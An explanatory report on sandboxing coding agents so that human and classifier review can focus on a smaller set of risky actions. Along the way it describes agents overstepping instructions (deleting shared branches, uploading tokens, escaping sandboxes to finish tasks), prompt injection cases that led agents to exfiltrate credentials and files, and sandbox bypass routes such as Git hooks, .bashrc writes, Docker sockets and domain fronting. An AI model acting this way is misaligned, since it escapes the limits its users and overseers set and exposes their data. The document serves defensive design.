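# Restricting AI agents so that limited review can focus on risky actions

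## What does it mean to shrink the set of risky actions?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, and the model proposes a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command. A program around the model carries out the call and returns the result, and the model proposes the next call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by this loop. Each tool call is one action. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents of this kind for programmers, and both can work on the programmer's own computer, which has private files, passwords and a network connection.

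An agent in that position can misread the task and delete the wrong files. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an attacker might put a comment in a downloaded file instructing the agent to send the user's passwords to some address.

The simplest safeguard is the permission prompt, which asks a person to approve an action before it runs. Claude Code, for example, shows the user a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command (`npm test`), then asks whether to proceed. The user can approve, approve every later command of the same form, hand such decisions to an automatic reviewer, or refuse. But when people get too many prompts, they stop reading them.

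The other approach is to limit what the actions can reach. A sandbox does this by isolating a program and restricting the files, network addresses and processes available to it. If the operating system stops an agent's commands from writing outside one folder, nobody has to check whether those commands would erase the rest of the disk. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company lets low-risk everyday actions run without interruption inside a bounded environment and stops higher-risk actions for review.

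Shrinking the set of risky actions means changing what an agent's actions can do so that fewer of them need someone's judgment. The boundary is the enforced limit on what those actions can reach, whatever the agent intends. An action is harmless by construction if the system prevents it from causing a stated kind of harm, so no one has to judge it. The actions that still need judgment form the remaining set.

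### One task, ten actions

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, a small program that checks whether other code gives the right answer. The agent takes ten actions.

| | Action | With full access to the machine | Inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the failing test | runs | runs |
| 2 | Search the project for the function under test | runs | runs |
| 3 | Read that function | runs | runs |
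| 4 | Run the tests to see the error | needs review | runs |
| 5 | Edit the function | needs review | runs |
| 6 | Run the tests again; a library turns out to be too old | needs review | runs |
| 7 | Download a newer version of the library from a public registry | needs review | needs review |
| 8 | Run the tests a third time | needs review | runs |
| 9 | Record the change in the project's local history | needs review | runs |
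| 10 | Push the change to the team's shared repository | needs review | needs review |

The full-access column follows Claude Code's basic permission rules, which, according to Anthropic, allow file reads without approval but require it for shell commands and file edits. Even running a test warrants approval, because a test is a program and with full access it can do anything its user can do, including reading a password file and sending it to a stranger. A reviewer can't tell from the command `npm test` whether the test will do this.

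The boundary in the last column has simple terms. The agent and every process it starts can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. They cannot read the places where the user keeps keys and passwords. They have no network connection, except to a host that a reviewer opens for a single command. Under those terms the test runs, the edit and the local record need no reviewer, and the remaining set falls from seven actions to two. (The example is invented, so the drop is an illustration and no measurement.)

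Real products come close to this boundary but don't match it by default. According to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026, the Claude Code sandbox lets shell commands write only to the working folder and a temporary one, and its list of allowed hosts starts empty. But sandboxed commands can read the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user blocks access to those files. The agent's built-in file editor runs outside the sandbox, under permission rules. A user who wants everything behind one boundary has to run the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine. OpenAI turns off Codex's network access by default, and according to its documentation page *Sandbox*, tools such as test runners and package managers inherit the limits of the agent that launched them.

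The third test run executes newly downloaded code, which might be malicious. It can run without review only because network access was closed again after the download. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, with an approval opening a host for one command. But when a user answers "Yes" to an ordinary prompt, the host stays open for the rest of the session, so later actions can reach it without review.

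The edit reaches other people only when the agent pushes it. No one reviews what the agent does inside the boundary, so it can write bad code into the function. The reviewer of the push therefore has to read the changed code. Approving the push just because pushing is routine would let the bad code through.

### Unlikely, judged safe, or unable

People call an action "safe" on three quite different grounds.

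Calling an action low-risk can mean that it is unlikely to do harm. This is a claim about the agent's habits, which training and instructions shape. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan, attacks on the model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Even for the same model, then, the likelihood of harm depends on who is attacking and how many times they try.

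An action may also be allowed because a person or a second model judged it safe. On several of its subscription plans, Anthropic now starts Claude Code in auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) answers most permission prompts in the user's place. OpenAI describes a similar feature in Codex as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". A faster reviewer can get through the remaining actions sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number that need review, and each verdict is only as reliable as the reviewer.

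The strongest reason to treat an action as safe is that it cannot do the harm, and only this reason removes it from the set of risky actions. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes Claude Code's permission decisions from its sandbox. Claude Code makes permission decisions before a command runs, based on the command's text and sometimes a classifier's output. The operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process, so the limit holds whatever command the model chose, even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

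Products mix different grounds for letting actions skip review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the project skip the classifier because people can review them later through version control, the system that keeps a project's history. This reason depends on recovery, so it applies well to a lost source file but poorly to a harmful script that somebody runs before reading the history.

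Calling an action "harmless" thus means that, given these assumptions, it cannot cause a particular harm. The test run inside the boundary cannot change files outside the project, and it cannot leak the source code as long as the network is closed, but it can wreck the project's own code. Anthropic similarly warns of its isolation options that any set-up with outgoing network access can leak data the agent can read, and any set-up with a writable project folder can alter the code in it. Even reading a file, which cannot alter it, can expose the model to an attacker's hidden instructions, and the contents go to the company that runs the model even when the agent is sandboxed.

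The assumptions behind a restriction need as much care as the harm it is meant to prevent. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, is off until the user turns it on. If a required component is missing, commands run without the sandbox unless the user has chosen otherwise. A command that fails inside the sandbox may be retried outside it, subject to the user's permission settings. Christodorescu and colleagues note more generally that a security assessment covers one version of the trusted components, one set of possible requests and one policy. A change to the components or the boundary calls for a new assessment.

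### Four sources of danger

Anthropic distinguishes three sources of danger from AI agents: misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model, and attacks from outside. Its description of auto mode divides misbehaviour by the model further, and the two lists combined give four sources.

The user may be careless or malicious. Some users ask the agent to bypass a check that annoys them or run a destructive command they do not understand.

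The agent may make a mistake or show too much initiative. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared repository. In others, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster or tried to restructure a live database. None of these agents had hostile intent, and each step looked like ordinary problem-solving.

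An outside attacker may redirect the agent through prompt injection or a conventional attack on the software around it. The agent may also pursue its own aims, which is what researchers usually mean when they call a model misaligned.

The sources can combine, as when an attacker works through a careless user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Along with routine set-up steps, the prompt asked the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, checking the agent's actions against the user's wishes gave no reason to flag them. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the agent's environment could have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing message and keeping the credentials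 out of reach.

Unlike judgment, a boundary does not depend on working out why an action happened. If the credentials are not in the sandbox, no one can steal them from there. But some of the four sources are more likely than others to find a gap in the boundary. A mistaken agent runs into a gap by chance, while an attacker looks for one, and so would an agent with its own aims. An agent may also escape a sandbox just to finish a task, as Anthropic has seen Claude models do. The user, by contrast, can often widen the boundary or switch it off.

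### Least privilege and the reference monitor

The idea is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for controlling access to stored data. One is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The familiar reason is to limit the damage from an accident. Saltzer and Schroeder add a reason that also applies to reviewing AI agents, which is that if a question of misuse arises, "the number of programs that must be audited is minimized".

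Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare in advance which permissions it needs, but an agent's purpose changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Under least privilege, the agent could only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asked for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose permission to write. The boundaries used in practice are usually coarser. In the ten-action example, the boundary lets the agent edit every file in the project, though the task required a change to only one function.

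The other precursor is the reference monitor. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried about a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run any program, which is close to the position of a coding agent today. It proposed a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The system must always invoke this component, nobody can be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to be sure that their analysis and tests of it are complete.

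The panel found that real machines failed these requirements. On one Honeywell system, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own region of memory but suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not solve the problem, because its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse.

Today's safeguards meet these requirements to varying degrees. The Claude Code sandbox resists tampering by denying writes to the settings files that grant permissions, even inside the project folder, so a command cannot loosen its own limits. It only partly meets the requirement of constant invocation, because it covers shell commands but leaves the built-in file tools to other rules. A language model used as a monitor fails the analysis requirement, because no one can examine its behaviour completely. Christodorescu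 and colleagues observe that if such a guard correctly denies forbidden requests 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%.

The old papers also explain why the harm must be specified. Saltzer and Schroeder call the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because the designer must show that they have considered every possible threat. Anderson's method accordingly starts by defining the threats the system must be secure against. An engineer can't check that "nothing bad can happen", but can test a specific claim such as "no process that the agent starts can write outside this folder".

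### Two conditions

Limited review is enough only if the agent cannot get around its restrictions and cannot cause serious harm without taking one of the remaining risky actions. A perfect reviewer of those actions would then prevent the harm. If either condition fails, even a perfect reviewer might not prevent it, because the harmful action might never come up for review.

A boundary can fail before it takes effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files trigger code before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, an attacker could put a settings file in a repository, and Claude Code would run a command from that file at start-up, before showing the prompt "Do you trust this folder?" Anthropic reports that the standard isolation tools held across its products, and that the flaws were in the parts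 it had built around them.

Harm can occur outside the remaining set of risky actions even when the boundary works as designed. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine with an allowlist, a list of permitted network destinations. The list included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network check allowed the upload because Anthropic's service was on the list.

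The ten-action example would have the same weakness after one change. Suppose the programmer tires of approving downloads and puts the package registry on the allowlist. This shrinks the remaining set from two actions to one, but a registry can accept uploads as well as serve downloads. A malicious library could now use the third test run to publish the team's private code there, using a key the attacker included in the library, and even a perfect review of the push would not reveal it.

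## Why does reviewing everything fail, and what would a smaller set gain?

People who approve an agent's actions one at a time seem to catch very few of the dangerous ones. The best evidence is an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in which they answered Claude Code's permission prompts in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

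Adding the human check to the classifier would have stopped almost no additional commands. The classifier stopped 937 commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier let through, so running both checks on every command would have stopped 943 and missed 110.

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The natural explanation is that people stop reading, though some of the drop could reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. Someone who clicks through quickly gets there sooner, and Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

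The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad approval. A programmer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work can look routine. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better in the comparison, and it does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in these sessions, though a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how an engineer behaves on a live system. Still, ownership would have to change people's behaviour enormously to account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

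Records of real work provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, assessing how much harm each contained and whether the user had asked for it. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

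### Approval as a habit

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate isn't by itself good evidence of careless review, because if one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. A comparison with plans is more informative. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans. People reject plans for being bad as well as for being dangerous, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing, but users are evidently willing to refuse an agent when they are shown something they can judge.

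Developers who carefully review their agents' code still often approve the agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

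Developers who knew about the risk weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines of a file have changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. The findings are self-reported by volunteers who do not represent developers in general, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and automated ones.

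Reviewing everything fails partly because prompts can leave out what a command will do, and partly because there are too many of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31, the prompt displayed a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, without its effects on the files. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

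That second reaction is common. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Many people who are prompted about every action therefore end up with no prompts at all. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so each needless prompt leaves less of it for the dangerous one. The evidence for this comes from modelling, with no human subjects, but it is consistent with the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers.

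People who review agents' code also seem to relax over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Fatigue could explain this pattern, but so could better agents or reviewers learning which changes to trust.

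Fatigue is only part of the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes delivered work with hidden defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. Reviewing fewer actions would give such reviewers more time for each one, but they would still need to learn what to look for.

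### Rare targets

Dangerous actions are rare, and people miss rare things more often than common ones. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for a target in cluttered images, somewhat like those on an airport baggage scanner. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Target rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell a target from a distractor, but it made them demand more evidence before reporting one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated that average. Inattention also seems to matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026),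 in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, link their 60 participants' misses to wandering thoughts.

The effect may be much stronger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

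It is less clear how far this extends beyond quick searches. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults who searched for tools among other objects. Those who could not change their answers missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. The others could press a key to correct their previous answer. They missed 4% when tools were common and 10% when they were rare, a difference that was not statistically reliable in a sample of that size. Many of the misses had evidently been hasty key presses by people who had seen the tool. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a study of radiologists that found no effect of rarity, and note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, whereas their own subjects took less than 3 seconds per display. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence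 effect with probe trials* cites later findings of the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and describes it as stubborn.

An approved command normally runs at once, so a permission prompt resembles the version of the task without the correction key. In one respect, though, the laboratory results look too pessimistic. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and people who approve an agent's commands seldom get such feedback.

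Nobody seems to have tested the prevalence effect on agent review. Anthropic's experimenters planted one dangerous command per session and did not vary how common such commands were, so their results can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of tiredness. The closest work is probably *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment with people who label rare events for AI systems. It treats their misses as a systematic bias. If so, averaging more labels would not solve the problem.

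A test on agents would not be hard to build. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest that banks periodically insert harmless but wrong actions into the approval queue, intercept them before they run, and record how many the reviewers catch. Varying the number of planted actions would show whether reviewers catch a smaller share of wrong actions when those are rare.

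### Model reviewers

A natural remedy is to have a model review every action, since models don't get bored. Two numbers describe a reviewer's performance: recall, the share of dangerous actions it catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of benign actions it flags. Any reviewer can raise its recall by flagging more actions, so neither number means much without the other.

Claude Code's auto mode shows this trade-off within a single system. Its classifier has a fast first stage that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and a second stage that reasons at more length about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic ran the March 2026 version on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of them, and the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. But adding the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. The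 share missed rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overstepping could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they include no overstepping that went unnoticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

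Anthropic later improved the classifier with the help of Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that were kept hidden from Anthropic throughout, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement did not come only from memorising examples. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

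Auto-review, OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, checks only requests to act outside the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that it approved 99.1% of real requests inside the company, a higher share than Claude Code's human users approve. They measured recall on mostly synthetic test sets whose sizes they do not give. For prompt injection, recall was 99.3% on attacks that ran an attacker's code, exposed secrets or uploaded data, but 90.2% when the set also included deletion and tampering. They considered many of the extra misses too minor to block. On the hard part of the MonitoringBench benchmark, they counted a run as a success if Auto-review would have rejected any action in it, which is easier than catching the harmful one.

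Auto-review did less well in an outside test, for which Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of roughly 70%. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the checks switched off, so the test could hardly measure what the classifier adds.

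All these reviewers do much worse when the user has not made clear what the agent may act on. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 prompts for auto mode that make the goal clear but leave the scope or the risk unclear. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks in November on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning that only the user's own files may be deleted.

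| Reviewer | Test set | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 planted commands | 13.6% | no figure |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | the same commands | 89% | no figure |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overstepping | 83% | |
| | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 94.3% | |
| | 10,000 real actions | | 0.4% |
| Auto mode after hardening | Apollo's synthetic attacks (size not given) | 93% | no figure |
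| Auto-review, April 2026 | synthetic overstepping (size not given) | 90.3% | |
| | synthetic prompt injection (size not given) | 99.3% | |
| | MonitoringBench, hard part (size not given) | 96.1% | |
| | real requests to leave the sandbox (size not given) | | at most about 0.9% |
| Auto mode, tested by Ji and colleagues | 160 actions in ambiguous tasks | 29.7% | 31.9% |
| Claude Code, tested by Yang and colleagues | 24 out-of-scope and 52 authorised actions | 46% | 37% |
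| Codex, same tasks | 84 and 116 | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen Code, same tasks | 35 and 49 | 20% | 31% |

In the last three rows, the checkers blocked out-of-scope and authorised actions at rates that did not differ significantly. The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, so these results show how badly a reviewer can do on hard cases and are not error rates for everyday work.

The cause was mostly missing information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made them out of scope appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger models did not reliably help, and with a stronger checker, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. But when Yang and colleagues added a statement of scope to each request, such as which environment and whose files the agent could touch, the products missed only 8–26% of the same out-of-scope actions and blocked 2–3% of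 the authorised ones. Agents working from the clearer requests proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. The scope statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions often won't be.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that such gaps make people indispensable, because no model can supply a fact that only the user knows. The results on scope support this, but the statement that helped was supplied before the work began, and no one had to approve each action to provide it. Wang and colleagues also complain that approval prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". Their argument supports asking people to set limits more than it supports asking them to review everything.

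### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate reviewer raises mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose a set of actions contains *h* harmful ones and *b* benign ones, and the reviewer has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. It raises *rh* real alarms and *fb* false ones, so

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{rh}{rh + fb}$$

The ratio of real to false alarms is (*r*/*f*) × (*h*/*b*). A better reviewer raises *r*/*f*, while a restriction that makes benign-looking actions harmless by construction raises *h*/*b*, because those actions no longer count toward *b*.

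Suppose a company's agents perform 10,000 actions in a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A model checks every action, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the benign ones. It therefore flags 9 harmful actions and about 100 benign ones. A human reviewer recognises every real alarm they read, but has time to read only 20 of the roughly 109 alarms, in random order. About 8% of the alarms are real, so the reviewer finds 1.7 of the 10 harmful actions on average.

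Now suppose a boundary makes 9,300 of the actions harmless, close to the proportion in an illustration OpenAI has given of its own Codex use. The same model reviews the other 700. It still flags 9 harmful actions, but only about 7 benign ones. The person reads all 16 alarms and finds the 9 harmful actions, without a better model or more time.

The model misses the tenth harmful action in both versions, but a smaller set makes it practical to use a model that flags more actions. The fast first stage of auto mode, with its false-positive rate of 8.5%, would raise about 850 false alarms on the full set and about 59 on the remaining 700 actions. A second, slower model or a larger team could review those 59.

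Harmful actions also become less rare, rising from 0.1% to 1.4% of what needs review and from 8% to 57% of the alarms. If the prevalence effect holds for agent review, the reviewer should also get better at recognising them. In the game with illegal items, players did badly when the items were rare and well when they were more common, with a similar gap between the two rates. But this is a guess based on a very different task, and the case for a smaller set does not depend on it.

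Not every alarm needs a human reader. Auto mode blocks whatever it flags and the agent looks for another way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. In the invented case, the company could let all 109 blocks stand and stop 9 harmful actions with no human review. The smaller set would then save little more than 93 needless retries. But some tasks require the blocked action. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials. In the other cases, somebody has to decide or the work stops, so the limit on human review matters again.

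### A harder remaining set

The case above optimistically assumes that the model errs as often on the remaining 700 actions as on the 9,300 that the boundary removed. Many of the removed actions, such as reading a file or running a test, are easy to judge. The remaining set contains the pushes, downloads and deletions, which are harder to judge because the answer depends on what the user meant.

If the false-positive rate in the remaining set is 5%, the model raises about 35 false alarms alongside the 9 real ones. The person can no longer read them all, and finds about 4 harmful actions in 20 readings. That is less than half as many as in the easy version, but still more than twice as many as when reviewing everything.

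At a false-positive rate of about 14.5%, the gain disappears, because the 700 actions produce the same 100 false alarms as the full 10,000 did. Yang and colleagues measured rates of 10–37% on ambiguous tasks, which lie on both sides of that threshold. There would also be no gain if the model had never raised false alarms on easy actions, since all its mistakes would already have come from the 700. How much a company gains therefore depends on how many of its false alarms come from actions that a boundary could make harmless.

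Recall can fall as well. At the 29.7% recall and 31.9% false-positive rate that Ji and colleagues found, the model would raise about 223 alarms on the 700 actions, 3 of them real. A person who read 20 of those alarms would find 0.3 harmful actions on average, no better than if they had picked 20 actions at random. If the remaining set contained only such cases, no amount of review would help until users gave clearer instructions.

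The other assumption is that the 9,300 actions are harmless. Suppose 4 of the 10 harmful actions can happen inside the boundary. The model then checks only 6 and flags 5.4 of them on average, and the person reads every alarm. The other 4 go ahead without review. Auto mode had this kind of gap in April. Its classifier doesn't check edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions that changed anything in the tests by Ji and colleagues. When the agents lacked the command they expected for cleaning up old files, they edited the records directly, and 92.9% of the out-of-scope actions in those tasks went through.

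| Invented case | Actions to review | Harmful among them | Alarms | Share real | Harmful actions found in 20 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 10 | 109 | 8% | 1.7 |
| 9,300 actions truly harmless | 700 | 10 | 16 | 57% | 9 |
| The same, with 5% false positives | 700 | 10 | 44 | 21% | 4.1 |
| 4 harmful actions possible inside the boundary | 700 | 6 | 12 | 44% | 5.4 |
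| Both problems together | 700 | 6 | 40 | 13% | 2.7 |

Even with both problems together, the person finds more than by reviewing everything. But the restriction leaves the 4 actions inside the boundary with no chance of being flagged and then read, however good the review of the other 700 actions is. When the model reviewed everything, each of the 4 had about a 1 in 6 chance.

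## Which restrictions make an action harmless by construction?

A company that wants 9,300 of its agents' 10,000 daily actions to run without review has to know what stops those actions from doing harm. Designers mostly use four mechanisms. They isolate the agent's processes from the rest of the machine, keep passwords and access tokens out of the agent's reach, hold its changes in a separate layer until someone accepts them, and replace general-purpose tools with narrow ones. A coding agent usually needs several of these because each prevents a different harm.

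### Isolating the agent's processes

Programs open files, start other programs and send data by making requests, called system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An operating-system sandbox starts a process under restrictions that the kernel applies to that process's system calls. Claude Code uses existing sandboxing software, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. If the agent runs `npm test` in the sandbox and the test launches a second program, that program inherits the restrictions, so its attempt to change a file in the user's home folder fails.

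According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, sandboxed commands on Linux get a private network with no direct connection to the outside. Their traffic can leave only through a proxy, a program that checks the requested host against an allowlist.

The sandbox prevents writes outside the permitted folders and connections to unlisted hosts, as long as the kernel has no flaw the agent's code can exploit. Sandboxed processes share a kernel with everything else on the machine, as do ordinary containers, which are packaged environments with their own view of files, processes and network. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that one kernel vulnerability is enough to escape from a container.

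Two stronger designs add a layer between the agent's code and the host's kernel. gVisor intercepts a container's system calls and handles most of them itself, so malicious code would have to break gVisor first, and even then would have limited access to the real kernel. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and code that takes over that kernel must still break the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends heavily on the hypervisor and the code that imitates hardware devices.

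| Isolation | What separates the agent's code from the host | Cost in speed, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | restrictions in the shared kernel | very low |
| Container | a separate view of files, processes and network, on the shared kernel | low |
| Container with gVisor | a program that handles most system calls | almost none for pure computation; up to 10–200 times slower for heavy opening and closing of files |
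| Virtual machine | a kernel of its own and a hypervisor | high, though the stripped-down Firecracker can start in under 125 milliseconds |

Practical needs often determine the choice of isolation. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a research system that offers a virtual machine for full isolation, but uses a container, which its designers consider weaker, when the user and agent both need the graphics processor. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a start-up community and a university, so the figure is only a rough indication of wider practice.

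Even a perfectly isolated agent can write files that someone later runs outside the sandbox. For example, Git, a version control program, can run scripts called hooks whenever a programmer records a change. If a sandboxed agent writes a hook and the programmer later records a change from an ordinary terminal, the hook runs with the programmer's full access. The standalone sandbox described in Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore blocks writes to the hooks folder and several settings files. On Linux, it builds the list of blocked paths at launch, so the list doesn't cover repositories the agent creates later in the session.

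OpenAI's Codex goes further by letting the agent read a project's `.git` folder but not write to it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This protects the hooks and the stored history. But Git also writes to that folder when it records a change, so the ninth action of the ten-action task would need a reviewer in Codex, though it needed none inside the invented boundary.

### Why file and network limits need each other

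Claude Code's sandbox doesn't hide credential files by default. If it limits where commands can write but leaves the network open, a malicious test could send out the user's SSH key, which grants access to other machines.

Blocking network access while leaving file access unrestricted also fails. The test could add a line to `.bashrc`, a script that runs when the user opens a terminal. The next time the user opened one, that line would run outside the sandbox, with network access, and send the key. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* therefore treats both limits as necessary and warns against settings that let one undermine the other.

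Local connections between programs can undermine both. Docker, a program that runs containers, receives commands through a local connection called a Unix socket. If the sandbox lets a process use this socket, the process can use Docker to take actions outside the sandbox that it could not take itself. Anthropic warns that this effectively gives the process access to the whole host.

The network limit also assumes that programs correctly name the host they are connecting to. Claude Code's built-in proxy reads the requested host name but not the encrypted contents, so a program can name an allowed host and reach another one behind it, a technique called domain fronting. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can inspect it, but someone has to set it up and make the programs in the sandbox trust its certificate.

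### Keeping credentials outside

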